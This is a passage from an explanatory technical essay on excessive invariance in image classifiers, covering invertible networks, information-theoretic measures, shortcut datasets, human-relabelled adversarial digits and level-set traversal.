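Metameric sampling shows what the discarded variables contain, and information theory can quantify it. Let H(y) be the uncertainty about the label y before anyone sees the image. For ten equally common digits, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Let H(y | z) be the uncertainty that remains once z is known. The mutual information I(y; z) is H(y) − H(y | z).

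Because the map from x to z_s and z_n is one-to-one, the two sets of variables together carry exactly the information in the image. Knowing the logits lowers the uncertainty about the label from H(y) to H(y | z_s), and the size of this drop is the information in the logits. Knowing the discarded variables as well may lower it further, and the size of that drop is the information they add. The total is the sum of the two:

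I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

The second term, I(y; z_n | z_s), is a poor score because it is close to zero for every accurate classifier on ordinary test images. If the logits already determine the label, the discarded variables can't add information about it, even when they contain the same information. Suppose a pixel planted in the corner identifies each digit's class, the logits follow that pixel, and the discarded variables encode the digit's shape. Then I(y; z_s) is 3.32 bits and I(y; z_n | z_s) is 0, although the model ignores the shape entirely when it classifies. The problem appears only on images where the pixel and the shape indicate different classes.

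Splitting the total in the other order gives I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n). The term I(y; z_n) includes the duplicated information, since it measures how much the discarded variables reveal about the label on their own. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* estimates it by training a second classifier to predict the label from z_n alone. On the spheres, this classifier did not show the failure that the main one showed in the same slice. On MNIST, it misclassified only 0.34% of digits using the 774 variables that the main classifier's decision ignored.

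Any such classifier gives a lower bound. If q(y | z_n) is the probability it gives to the correct label, then

I(y; z_n) ≥ H(y) + E[ log q(y | z_n) ],

where E averages over images. The two sides are equal only if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right. A low error therefore proves that the information is there. A high error may mean that the information is missing, or just that the second classifier was too weak to find it. Anyone comparing two models would have to use the same second classifier for both, and even then one model might store the information in a form that suits it better.

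Information about the label is a more useful measure here than information about the whole image. Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020) point out in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* that the mutual information between an image and the network's variables is infinite when the map is one-to-one, so every invertible network would get the same score. They get a finite value by adding a little noise to the image first. Information about the label is already finite, because it cannot exceed the label's entropy, H(y).

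Achille and Soatto had earlier used a similar technique for the opposite purpose, to measure how much information a network retains about a nuisance. They covered MNIST digits with random clutter and trained a discriminator to tell whether a clutter pattern and an internal representation came from the same image. This method works on a layer of an ordinary network, but only for a nuisance that the tester can generate.

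### Two identical classifiers with opposite scores

A small example shows a more basic weakness in using the second classifier's error as a score. Each input consists of two numbers: a is 1 or −1 and determines the label, and b is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the label. One network uses a as its logit and discards b. Another performs one more additive coupling step and discards b + 10a instead.

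Both networks are invertible and classify every possible input correctly. A second classifier trained on b can only guess the value of a, but one trained on b + 10a is always right, because b + 10a lies between 10 and 11 when a is 1 and between −10 and −9 when a is −1. By this score, one network is perfect and the other discards everything that matters, even though they always make the same decisions.

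Metameric sampling would avoid this mistake, because an input with a logit of 1 still has a = 1 and the same true label whatever discarded value the tester inserts. So the second classifier is a good way to find suspicious networks, but a tester still has to check what happens when the discarded variables change.

### Training the network to leave nothing behind

The same second classifier can also take part in training. The standard loss, cross-entropy, rewards the network for giving the correct label a high probability and does nothing about duplicates among the discarded variables. The independence cross-entropy loss adds a term for them:

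min over θ, max over φ of E[ −log p(y | z_s) + log q(y | z_n) ].

Here θ is the main network's weights and φ is the second classifier's weights. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. In the second term, training adjusts φ so that the second classifier predicts the label from z_n as well as possible, which tightens the lower bound, and adjusts θ to make that prediction harder. The full objective also has a likelihood term, which pushes the variables towards independence from one another.

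With the new loss, the second classifier's error on MNIST rose from 0.34% to 27.70%. The metamers now kept the original digit's class when the researchers moved its discarded variables towards those of another digit.

An error of 27.70% is far below chance, which is 90% for ten digits. Fano's inequality limits how uncertain a label can be if some method usually guesses it, so each error rate gives a minimum for the label information in z_n. If all digits are equally common, the label carries 3.32 bits. An error of 0.34% implies that z_n holds at least 3.28 of them, and an error of 27.70% implies at least 1.59, or roughly half. The new loss therefore left at least that much label information in place, and a stronger second classifier might find more.

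This matters for Theorem 6 of the paper, which says when the logits will hold all the available information about the label even after the data have changed. It assumes that training has brought I(y; z_n) down to zero. It also assumes that the change in the data doesn't make the discarded variables more informative than they were. Since mutual information can't be negative, I(y; z_n) is then still zero after the change, and the split in the other order gives

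I(y; x) = I(y; z_s | z_n).

The logits hold all the information about the label only if the discarded variables add none, either alone or in combination with the logits. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither flip alone reveals anything about the label, but the two together determine it, so a second classifier given only one flip would detect no information.

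*Adversarial Examples* calls it a strong constraint to require that the discarded variables hold no information after the change. The MNIST result supports that criticism, because even the network trained for this purpose didn't meet the first assumption. The theorem's conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. If altered data made a model answer "4" for every 3 and "3" for every 4, its answers would still carry full information about the label, even though they would all be wrong.

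### Later invertible classifiers

Later invertible classifiers approach the theorem's condition differently. The network of Ardizzone and colleagues gives each class a centre in the space of all the variables, with no fixed split between logits and discarded variables. Training pushes the images of each class towards a round, bell-shaped cloud around that class's centre. If all classes are equally common, the network picks the class with the nearest centre.

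Most directions also have no effect on such a network's answer. If a point moves at right angles to every line between centres, its squared distance to each centre changes by the same amount, so the class probabilities stay the same. With 1,000 classes, those lines span at most 999 directions, which leaves at least 149,529 others in a space of 150,528 variables. A tester could swap the coordinates along these other directions between two images, just as in a RevNet. If the clouds had exactly the intended shape, however, these coordinates would have the same distribution for every class, so a second classifier could not use them to beat chance.

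*Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) describes such networks trained on ImageNet, with a setting β that shifts the emphasis of training from the shape of the clouds to accuracy. At β = 1, the network labelled 67.30% of images correctly. With all the emphasis on accuracy, it reached 76.27%, close to the 77.40% of a ResNet-50 tested in the same way, but it needed about twice as much computation as the ResNet-50. So a competitive invertible classifier exists, but the more accurate versions are those whose training does the least to keep label information out of the ignored directions.

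The invertible networks' robustness results were mixed and concern only nuisance changes. Attackers needed perturbations about twice as large to fool these networks as to fool the ResNet, but on images with noise, blur or weather effects, the invertible networks did no better than the ResNet at any setting.

Invertible networks are still a specialist tool for classification. *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation* (2025) uses one to classify images of galaxies and show what would change the answer. The largest recent invertible networks are image generators. *Flowing Backwards* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well generators of this type classify ImageNet photographs. Standard ones did poorly, but they improved considerably when training aligned their internal features with those of an existing vision model. A comparison limited to invertible networks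 would leave out most classifiers in use.

### Planting a clue and taking it away

The last test in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* needs only a model's labels, so it runs on any architecture. Its dataset, shiftMNIST, adds an easy clue to each training image and breaks the link between clue and label in the test images. In one version, the clue is a single pixel whose position gives away the digit. In the other, every digit class has its own type of background texture during training, and the test images pair digits with textures at random. A model that learned the clue instead of the digit's shape will do badly. Error on the shifted test images was:

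| Model | Planted pixel | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, standard loss | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The networks rank in the same order for both clues. From the top row to the bottom, error fell by 39.1 points for the pixel and 27.8 for the texture. The new loss accounts for 22.4 and 13.7 of those points, respectively, based on a comparison of the two invertible networks. The rest came from replacing the ResNet with an invertible network while keeping the standard loss.

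This score requires no human judgments, because the dataset supplies each digit's label, and it can be compared with chance performance. The ResNet's 87.8% error on textures is barely better than guessing. But the error doesn't separate the two failures, since a 3 that gets the label 7 because of its texture can count as either, depending on the reference image. The test also covers only clues that somebody thought to plant, and a model might ignore parts of a digit for reasons unrelated to a shortcut.

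Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs of water birds and land birds, offers more realistic clues. It mostly shows each type against its matching background, so a model can learn the background instead of the bird. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compares ordinary classifiers with ones built from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. To classify a photograph, a diffusion model adds noise to it, tries to remove the noise once for each possible class and picks the class that leaves the smallest error. Its training covers the whole image, so it can't learn only the easiest clue.

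On Waterbirds, standard training reached 88.8% accuracy on ordinary test images but only 32.2% on the worst group, while the diffusion classifier reached 96.8% and 79.4%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the misleading clue, the diffusion classifier was slightly less accurate than standard training on ordinary images (91.2% against 92.4%) but much more accurate on the worst group (69.4% against 50.5%). A developer choosing by ordinary accuracy on CelebA would have picked the model that relied more on gender.

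Other pairs of models swap ranks from one clue to the next. Just Train Twice, which retrains a network with extra weight on the images it first got wrong, scored 32.9% on the worst group in Waterbirds, slightly above standard training. On CelebA, it scored 42.1%, more than eight points below standard training.

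## How do models do on altered images that people have relabelled?

Altering images until people relabel them, then checking which models give the new label, tests excessive invariance more directly than planting clues does. Tramèr and colleagues did this with six MNIST classifiers, showing them all the same altered digits. Their comparison of models is the clearest so far, but its numbers support fewer rankings than the results table suggests.

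### Turning one digit into another

The attack doesn't need access to any model. It starts from a test digit, say an 8, and searches for a small change that would turn it into another digit. The candidates are training digits with other labels, excluding the 20% that look least typical. The attack tries many versions of each candidate, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to six pixels, sheared by up to 20% and resized by up to 50%. These changes shouldn't affect which digit people see. It then keeps the version closest to the 8, which might be a 3 that lies almost on top of it.

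The next step depends on how the budget limits the change. One version limits the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 distance). It marks every pixel where the 8 and the aligned 3 differ by more than half the grey scale, and a clustering algorithm groups these pixels into patches. Some patches turn the 8 into a 3, such as those covering the strokes that close the 8's left side. Others only reflect a slightly different slant or a longer tail. The attack builds an image for every combination of patches (eight images for three patches), and a generative network scores how plausible each one is as a digit of its class. This step halves the number of changed pixels on average, and the successful images differ from their originals by an average of 25.9 pixels.

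The other version limits the change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ distance) to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Here the researchers chose the target digits in advance, so a 1, for example, is always changed towards a 7 or a 4. The attack shifts each pixel as far towards the aligned target as the limit allows. At 0.4, a black pixel can become dark grey but not white, so new strokes are faint and old ones don't fully disappear.

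One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget.

### What 40 people saw

Forty evaluators each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. On 98 of the 100 unmodified test digits, all the evaluators gave the same label. The altered digits changed people's labels at very different rates:

| Alteration | Images with a new label |
|---|---|
| Pixel count, automated | 55% |
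| Budget 0.3, automated | 21% |
| Budget 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Budget 0.4, automated | 37% |
| Budget 0.4, by hand | 88% |

With a budget of 0.4, the automated attack found fewer than half as many label changes as a person with an image editor. At 0.3, the two did about equally well, which suggests that many digits can't become another digit within that budget.

The paper's counts for the pixel attack add up to 107, although there were only 100 images. It reports that at least 70% of evaluators agreed on a new label for 55 images and on the old label for 34, with no consensus on 18. The study's earlier workshop version, by Jacobsen and colleagues, gives 48, 34 and 18, which add up to 100. It also gives 14 new labels at budget 0.3, where its table has 21%. In both papers, the images for the model test were chosen by plurality, meaning the label that more evaluators picked than any other.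 The figures of 55 and 21 are therefore probably plurality counts, which would mean that seven images in each set, a third of the smaller set, fell short of 70% agreement.

Each image also had few raters. Forty people each judged 50 altered digits, giving 2,000 judgements across 300 automated images and the handmade ones, an average of fewer than seven per image.

### Six models on the relabelled digits

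Five of the six models have some defence against small perturbations. Two were adversarially trained, one against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel (ℓ∞ PGD) and one against changes within a straight-line distance of 2 from the original image (ℓ2 PGD). ℓ0 Sparse uses a Fourier transform to withstand changes to a few pixels. ABS (analysis by synthesis) has a separate generative network for each digit and picks the digit whose network fits the image best. Binary-ABS is a variant for black-and-white images. The sixth model is a standard ResNet-18 with no defence.

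All six models labelled 99% of unmodified digits correctly. The next table shows how often each agreed with people on the altered digits that people had relabelled. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the numbers of images that the percentages imply, such as 44 out of 55. Only the 18% for ABS doesn't quite fit a whole number of images, as it matches 7 out of 37 only if rounded down.

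| Model | Pixel count (55 images) | Budget 0.3 (21 images) | Budget 0.4 (37 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% (68–88) | 33% (17–55) | 51% (36–67) |
| ABS | 58% (45–70) | 14% (5–35) | 18% (9–34) |
| ℓ∞ PGD | 56%* (43–69) | 0% (0–15) | 16%* (8–31) |
| Binary-ABS | 47% (35–60) | 0% (0–15) | 8% (3–21) |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 38% (27–51) | 19%* (8–40) | 27%* (15–43) |
| ℓ2 PGD | 27%* (17–40) | 5%* (1–23) | 19%* (9–34) |

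An asterisk marks a test outside the limits the defence was designed for. For example, the pixel-count attack can turn a black pixel fully white, but the ℓ∞ PGD model was trained only on changes of up to 0.3. That model's errors on those images are real, but they don't contradict its makers' claims. Scores without an asterisk are stronger evidence against the defended models. Binary-ABS keeps the original label for 60% of digits under a standard attack at budget 0.4, which normally counts as impressive robustness. On relabelled digits within the same budget, its label differs from the human label 92% of the time.

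Models tend to do worst on the kind of change they were built to withstand. ℓ0 Sparse ranks fifth on the images altered under a pixel-count limit but second on the other two sets, where Binary-ABS and ℓ∞ PGD rank at or near the bottom. Even with the same attack method and the same group of evaluators, the ranking of the defended models depends on how the size of a change is measured.

### Which differences are large enough to trust?

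Many of the intervals overlap, but comparing them by eye is too crude because all six models labelled the same images. A better way to compare two models is to count the images that only one of them got right. If the two were equally good, each should have got about half of these images right.

The undefended network was right on 44 of the 55 pixel-count images and ABS on 32. The published percentages don't show how many images only one of the two models got right, but they do set limits. The undefended network was wrong on 11 images. If ABS got all 11 right, the undefended network alone was right on 23 others, and a split at least as uneven as 23 to 11 has a probability of 0.058 if the models are equally good. If ABS got none of the 11 right, the split is 12 to 0 and the probability is 0.0005. The undefended network is therefore probably better than ABS on these images, but the probability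 could be just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The same calculation for the other pairs gives a short list of safe rankings:

- On the pixel-count images, the undefended network beats the other four defended models however the errors overlap.
- At budget 0.4, it beats every model except possibly ℓ0 Sparse.
- At budget 0.3, only its lead over the two models that scored zero is safe.
- Among the defended models, ABS and ℓ∞ PGD both beat ℓ2 PGD on the pixel-count images. No other order is safe on any set.

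Even this list is based on a slightly lenient threshold, because about two of the 45 comparisons would pass it by luck if all the models were equally good. The calculation also doesn't account for how much the result would change if someone trained the same model again.

The choice of undefended network matters too. In the 2019 workshop version, the undefended baseline agreed with people on 54% of the relabelled pixel-count images, slightly below ABS (58%) and ℓ∞ PGD (56%), whose scores are the same in both papers. At budget 0.3, the undefended baseline, ABS and ℓ0 Sparse all scored 0% in the workshop version, but 33%, 14% and 19% respectively in the later paper. The claim that every robust model does worse than an undefended one therefore holds for the 2020 ResNet-18 but not for the 2019 baseline.

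The results also don't support inferring a model's invariance from its ordinary robustness instead of using human labels. When an attacker could change 25 pixels, Binary-ABS still classified 63% of digits correctly, ℓ0 Sparse 45%, ABS 43% and ℓ2 PGD 40%, while ℓ∞ PGD and the undefended network classified none correctly. The rank correlation between these figures and agreement with people on the pixel-count images is about −0.43, which is weak evidence with only six models. ABS and ℓ2 PGD are almost equally robust by this measure, but ABS's labels matched people's more than twice as often.

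### What the percentages leave out

All six models agreed with people more often at budget 0.4 than at 0.3, by 4 to 18 percentage points. The smaller budget looks like the stronger attack because the table includes only images that people relabelled. The images in the 0.3 set all gained a new label after a small change. They are harder for a model than images that needed a larger change, because the model has less to react to.

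Counting errors per 100 attempted digits removes the paradox. The undefended network wrongly labelled 14 relabelled digits at a budget of 0.3 and 18 at 0.4. The number rose from 18 to 30 for ABS and from 21 to 31 for ℓ∞ PGD. Counting this way doesn't change the models' order within a set, since all were tested on the same images, but it changes any comparison between sets. A leaderboard that mixed results from different budgets would need to report both figures.

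The score also counts any answer other than the new label as an error, even if the model's output changed. So 100% minus the agreement rate is only an upper limit on how often a model was excessively invariant.

More seriously, the table omits the altered digits that people still gave their old label, which are the majority at both ℓ∞ budgets. A model that switched to the target digit at the slightest edit would score very well, because the score does not penalise switching too early. The undefended network may benefit from this. It has the best score in every column but got 0% in all three of the paper's standard robustness tests.

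### A certified model that keeps the wrong label

Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence by Zhang and co-authors, which mathematically guarantees that the model gives the original label for at least 87% of test digits, however an attacker alters them within a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automated images at that budget, the model kept the original label 96 times, consistent with the guarantee. Its labels matched people's on only 63% of those images, or 60% according to the paper's introduction. On the 50 handmade images, they matched 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

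The certified model scored 63% on the automated images and 12% on the handmade set, but the difference is very little evidence about the model itself. People relabelled 37 of the 100 automated images, so a program that always returned the original label would have agreed with them on the other 63. On the handmade set, where people relabelled 88%, the same program would have scored at most 12%. The certified model changed its answer from the original label on only four of the automated images, so it matched people's new label on at most four of the 37 relabelled digits, or 11%. This is the figure to compare with the other models' results at budget 0.4, and it puts the certified model near Binary-ABS.

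The proof correctly guarantees that the model gives the same answer throughout a region, but the test shows that the region contains digits of other classes. Extending the guarantee to more digits or a larger budget would make the problem worse.

### Why robustness training makes this worse

The six models differ in architecture, training and purpose, so comparing them can't show that robustness itself causes the failures. In a second experiment better suited to that question, Tramèr and colleagues trained one architecture several times, changing only the maximum perturbation size used in adversarial training, from 0 to 0.4. They also trained a parallel series to be robust to changes in a few pixels.

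Training with larger budgets made the network more robust, as intended. Under attack at 0.3, it labelled 6% of digits correctly after training at 0.2 and 92% after training at 0.3. Under attack at 0.4, raising the training budget from 0.3 to 0.4 increased accuracy from 7% to 90%. But on relabelled digits, models trained with larger budgets agreed with people less, and even those trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with them less than the undefended model did.

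Training at 0.2 gave the network almost no robustness at 0.3, but made it do worse than an undefended network on digits altered by 0.3 or more. A cautious developer who picks a small budget can therefore still end up with some excessive invariance.

It may seem odd that a network can ignore changes that turn one digit into another and still label 99% of test digits correctly. The paper explains this with a small mathematical model. Each input has a hidden class z, which is 1 or −1, and several features:

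- x₁ = z/2, the only feature that determines the oracle's label;
- x₂, which is 1 or −1 and matches z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2;
- d further features, each drawn from a bell curve with mean z/√d and variance k.

In the real world, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ matches the class only 50.5% of the time, so it is almost useless for predicting the class. But people who build datasets centre the digits, straighten them and remove unusual cases, which reduces the variation in irrelevant features. The model represents this by lowering k to 1 + α for some small α. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the class about 95% of the time.

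A classifier that uses only x₂ is right on about 95% of the dataset. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.99 can't alter its answer, because lowering x₂ from 1 by 0.99 leaves it positive. The classifier therefore does very well by the usual measure. But if the attacker lowers x₁ from 0.5 to −0.1, x₁ crosses zero and the true label changes, while the classifier's answer stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues call features like x₂ overly robust.

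The opposite failure also occurs in the same model. If the labels have a few errors, the classifier with the best ordinary accuracy also uses the d weak features. Each carries little information, but together they can outweigh the other features. An attacker can therefore change the classifier's answer by shifting each weak feature by an amount on the order of 1/√d, which is about 0.01 for 10,000 features.

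The explanation suggests that developers could vary irrelevant features at random during training, so that those features no longer predict the label. Tramèr and colleagues applied this idea to digits by training networks against an attacker who rotated and shifted each image before adding noise within the budget. These networks agreed with people on the relabelled digits more often than networks trained against noise alone, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network. High robustness also became harder to reach as the budget grew, which is expected if people would relabel some of the altered digits. The remedy requires developers to know which features are irrelevant, and others are less obvious than rotation and position.

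### Training on the relabelled digits themselves

Adversarial training adds sensitivity-based examples to the training data, and it can also include invariance-based ones. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried this on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They generated training images with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm and tested on the handmade ones.

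Rauter and colleagues compared the algorithm's labels with labels from ten people, who each judged 500 altered digits. The algorithm's labels were often wrong. When images with those labels were added to the training data, an ordinary network's accuracy on unmodified digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. With the human labels, it fell only to 95.0%. This is a practical reason not to automate the labelling, because at the success rates that Tramèr and colleagues measured, any rule that gives every altered image its new label, or every one its old label, will be wrong about many of them.

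Even with human labels, adding the new images after the other training had finished didn't help. What worked better was joint training, which used both kinds of altered image at once:

| Training | Unmodified digits | Sensitivity attack | Relabelled digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Joint | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adversarial training lowered the score on relabelled digits by 22 points, which confirms the trade-off with a different network and test set. Joint training recovered 13 of those points but lowered ordinary robustness by about ten points.

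To say which model is best overall, Rauter and colleagues combined the two scores:

combined robustness = ψ · (score on relabelled digits) + (1 − ψ) · (score under sensitivity attack).

The weight ψ is the share of invariance-based examples among the attacks a model is expected to face. This is one of the few published attempts at a single number for both failures, and the winner depends on ψ:

| Training | ψ = 0.25 | ψ = 0.5 | ψ = 0.95 |
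|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 40% | 76% |
| Adversarial | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| Joint | 77% | 75% | 71% |

Adversarial training does best when ψ is below 0.430, joint training does best between 0.430 and 0.898, and ordinary training does best above 0.898. Nobody knows the real share of each attack, and it would differ between uses, so it makes more sense to report the two scores separately and let readers apply their own weight.

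The boundaries are also not accurate to three decimals. Joint training was unstable, and the same run scored 87% and 76% after 923 rounds but 79.0% and 71.0% at the end. With the earlier scores, joint training would win for every ψ from about 0.10 to 0.96. Choosing the best round by its test results would be unfair to the other models, but a change this large shows that one run is weak evidence. Each score also comes from only 100 images.

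### Photographs

No equivalent test appears to exist for photographs. Such a test would rank both ordinary and robust classifiers on a fixed set of real photographs that had been edited into another class and labelled by many people. Image generators can now make these edits look natural, so the harder part is probably collecting the labels and agreeing on which edits to allow.

The MNIST method doesn't transfer to photographs. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested several ways of changing what people see in a photograph within a straight-line distance of 30. Blending in another photograph from the target category, much as Tramèr and colleagues blend digits, had no effect on people's answers, and changes designed with an ordinary network had almost none. But when the changes were designed with an adversarially trained network,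 about 90% of answers no longer named the original category. When these changes aimed for a specific category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from nine animal categories. Longer viewing made little difference.

Images like these could form a test set, since people's labels change and we can check whether a classifier's labels change in the same way. Gaziv and colleagues instead used them to compare the networks that guided the changes. A ranking of classifiers on such a set would also favour the guiding network and those closely related to it, because the changes were chosen to alter that network's own classification.

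This problem is extreme for the CIFAR-10 images that gained a new class in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues. The researchers chose those images because their own model gave them the same new label as people did, so that model would score 100% on them and no other model could score higher.

Borji's images fail for another reason, which is that at the two largest distances they lost their old label without gaining a new one. His five participants chose "cannot tell" on 78% and 83% of trials at those distances.

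Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, searched for images that two models confidently label differently, for instance as a 7 and a 3, rather than altering an existing image. At least one of the two models must be wrong whatever people answer, so the search needs no human labels. Thirty people then rated 720 such images and 100 ordinary ones for how likely each digit was to be present, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the outputs of nine MNIST models.

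ABS did better than all the ordinary networks. Where a network with ℓ2 adversarial training disagreed with another conventional classifier and the image showed traces of a digit, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. This is nearly the reverse of the order on the relabelled digits, where the undefended network came first and ℓ2 PGD did worst on the pixel-count images. The likely reason is that images made by the search mostly expose excessive sensitivity, while the small edits to real digits expose excessive invariance. An ordinary network can classify a pattern as a 3 when it means nothing to people, but the search has to produce something closer to a real digit before a robust network will classify it as one.

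*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, applied this approach to 1,008 photograph-like pictures made with an image generator. Two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed on every picture. For example, one classifier called a picture a lion and the other called it a container ship. Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the others about 86% of the time, so most pictures had a reasonably clear label.

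The four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures aimed at them. The average had to be 50%, because the two models each picture was aimed at always gave opposite answers and each person could agree with only one. The informative result is that none of the four stood out, although one could have. In a simulation where people's choices followed a single model, that model reached about 86% agreement.

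Reznik and colleagues then tested 17 other robust models from RobustBench on all the pictures. This comparison is fairer because none of these models had influenced the images. Their agreement with people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%. Agreement had no significant relationship with robust accuracy, which the leaderboard ranks by, or with ordinary accuracy or model size.

The result doesn't test the trade-off on MNIST directly, because all 17 models had adversarial training, with no undefended network for comparison. The pictures also have no original version. If a model labels one a lion and people label it a container ship, the model is wrong, but not because it kept the label of an earlier image.

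## How large is the region a model treats as one class?

A classifier gives the same label to a region of images. If the region for "goose" also contains pictures that people would call dogs, the model is too invariant, and the size of the region could serve as a score. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) study such regions in ordinary networks that classify photographs. Their method produces several numbers for each model, and the worst model differs from one number to another.

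### Level sets and the gradient

Let fʲ(x) be the confidence, between 0 and 1, that a model gives to class j for image x. The level set and the superlevel set of class j at confidence p are

L(p, j) = { x : fʲ(x) = p },  L⁺(p, j) = { x : fʲ(x) ≥ p }.

If confidence were height on a map, a level set would be a contour line, and a superlevel set would be all the land at or above the contour's height.

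A walker stays on a contour line by moving at right angles to the steepest slope, and the same is true here. Suppose a path γ(t) lies inside a level set. The confidence along it is constant, so its rate of change is zero. By the chain rule, that rate is the product of the gradient and the path's direction:

∇fʲ(γ(t)) · γ′(t) = 0.

Every direction that preserves confidence is therefore at right angles to the gradient. Attacks such as PGD instead move roughly along the gradient.

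This condition rules out only one direction. For a photograph stored as 150,528 numbers, that leaves 150,527 directions, and Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the level set has that many dimensions wherever the gradient isn't zero. The number is the same for every model with the same input size, so we can't use it to rank them. Their level sets can differ only in how far they extend and which images they contain.

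### Level Set Traversal

The search starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image, such as a Scottish terrier, while keeping the model's confidence in "goose" high. It has four settings: the maximum number of steps m, the fraction η of the remaining distance to cover at each step, the size ε of a small correction, and the largest acceptable drop in confidence δ. From the current image x, each step works as follows:

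1. Compute the remaining difference, Δ = target − x.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss for "goose". The loss is minus the logarithm of the confidence, so g points in the direction in which confidence falls fastest.
3. Find the part of Δ that lies along g. This is c·g, where c = (g · Δ) / ‖g‖².
4. Remove that part and take a fraction of the rest: η(Δ − c·g).
5. Update the correction by subtracting εg from its previous value (zero at the start) and limiting every entry to between −ε and ε.
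6. Add the results of steps 4 and 5 to x.
7. If confidence in "goose" is now more than δ below its value for the source, stop and return the previous image. Otherwise, repeat from the new image, up to m times.

The correction is necessary because level sets curve, so a straight step at right angles to the gradient ends slightly off the level set.

In a two-number example, the "image" is (a, b) and the loss is (a² + b²)/10, so the level sets are circles around the origin. The source is (1, 0), where the confidence is e^(−0.1) = 0.905, and the target is (3, 4), where it is 0.082. The difference Δ is (2, 4) and the gradient g is (0.2, 0), so c = 0.4/0.04 = 10 and c·g = (2, 0). Subtracting c·g from Δ leaves (0, 4). With η = 0.1, the main step is (0, 0.4), and with ε = 0.1, the correction is (−0.02, 0). The new point is (0.98, 0.4), where the confidence is 0.894. A step straight towards the target,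 to (1.2, 0.4), would have lowered the confidence to 0.852.

In two dimensions, the search can only follow the circle. With tiny steps and no correction, it would stop at (0.6, 0.8), the point on the circle nearest the target, which is still four units away. In a photograph, the search has 150,527 directions to choose from and usually gets very close to the target.

For ImageNet, Balasubramanian and colleagues used 400 steps, η = 0.01, ε = 0.002 and δ = 0.2. A standard ResNet-50 stayed highly confident in "goose" along the whole path from a photograph of a goose to an image that looked like a photograph of a terrier. They found the same for every pairing of five photographs, which showed a goose, a terrier, a meerkat, an academic gown and a cleaver. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, some final images contained faint traces of the source photograph.

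The search works on any network with usable gradients, and 100 searches take about 102 seconds on one graphics card. Testing a ResNet-50 on 1,000 source images with five targets each would therefore take about 85 minutes.

### Why a model can have both failures

Balasubramanian and colleagues use a linear map to show how the two failures are connected. If the output is A·x, where A is an invertible matrix, no two inputs have the same output. Invariance therefore depends only on the smallest singular value, σ_min, which is the smallest factor by which A stretches any input. Sensitivity depends on the largest singular value, σ_max.

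A matrix that multiplies one input by 10 and the other by 0.1 has a condition number, σ_max/σ_min, of 100. Dividing the matrix by 10 lowers the first factor to 1 but also lowers the second to 0.01, so the output barely reacts to the second input. Multiplying it by 10 raises the second factor to 1 but also raises the first to 100. Rescaling leaves the ratio at 100, so it can reduce oversensitivity to the first input only by worsening insensitivity to the second, and vice versa.

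The condition number, which is the ratio of a map's largest stretch to its smallest, would be infinite for every classifier that maps 150,528 numbers to 1,000 class scores, because such a map sends most directions to zero. The ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the output, which would be useful in a score, but a ratio of 1 wouldn't be ideal, since the map would then react to noise as strongly as to a semantic change of the same size. A good classifier should react much more in some directions than in others, and the ratio doesn't show whether it reacts in the right ones.

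### What the researchers measured

Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the search from about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with five random targets for each. They then calculated four kinds of measure:

- **Distance to the target** compares the search's final image with the target. The main version, LPIPS, compares the activations of the two images inside another network, to approximate how different they look to people. A smaller distance means more under-sensitivity.
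- **Average path confidence** is the mean confidence in the source class along straight lines from the source to the final images.
- **Average triangle confidence** is the mean confidence over mixtures of the source and two final images. The researchers sampled 66 evenly spaced mixtures from each triangle, and each source has ten triangles.
- **Triangle fraction** is the share of those mixtures for which confidence is no more than a chosen amount below its value for the source.

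They tested ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and combines information across them. They used a standard version of each model and one adversarially trained at 4/255. The first table gives the average distances on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. RMSE is the root-mean-square pixel difference, and SSIM is a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images.

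| Model | RMSE | Largest pixel change | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.990 | 0.002 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.973 | 0.024 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.915 | 0.057 |
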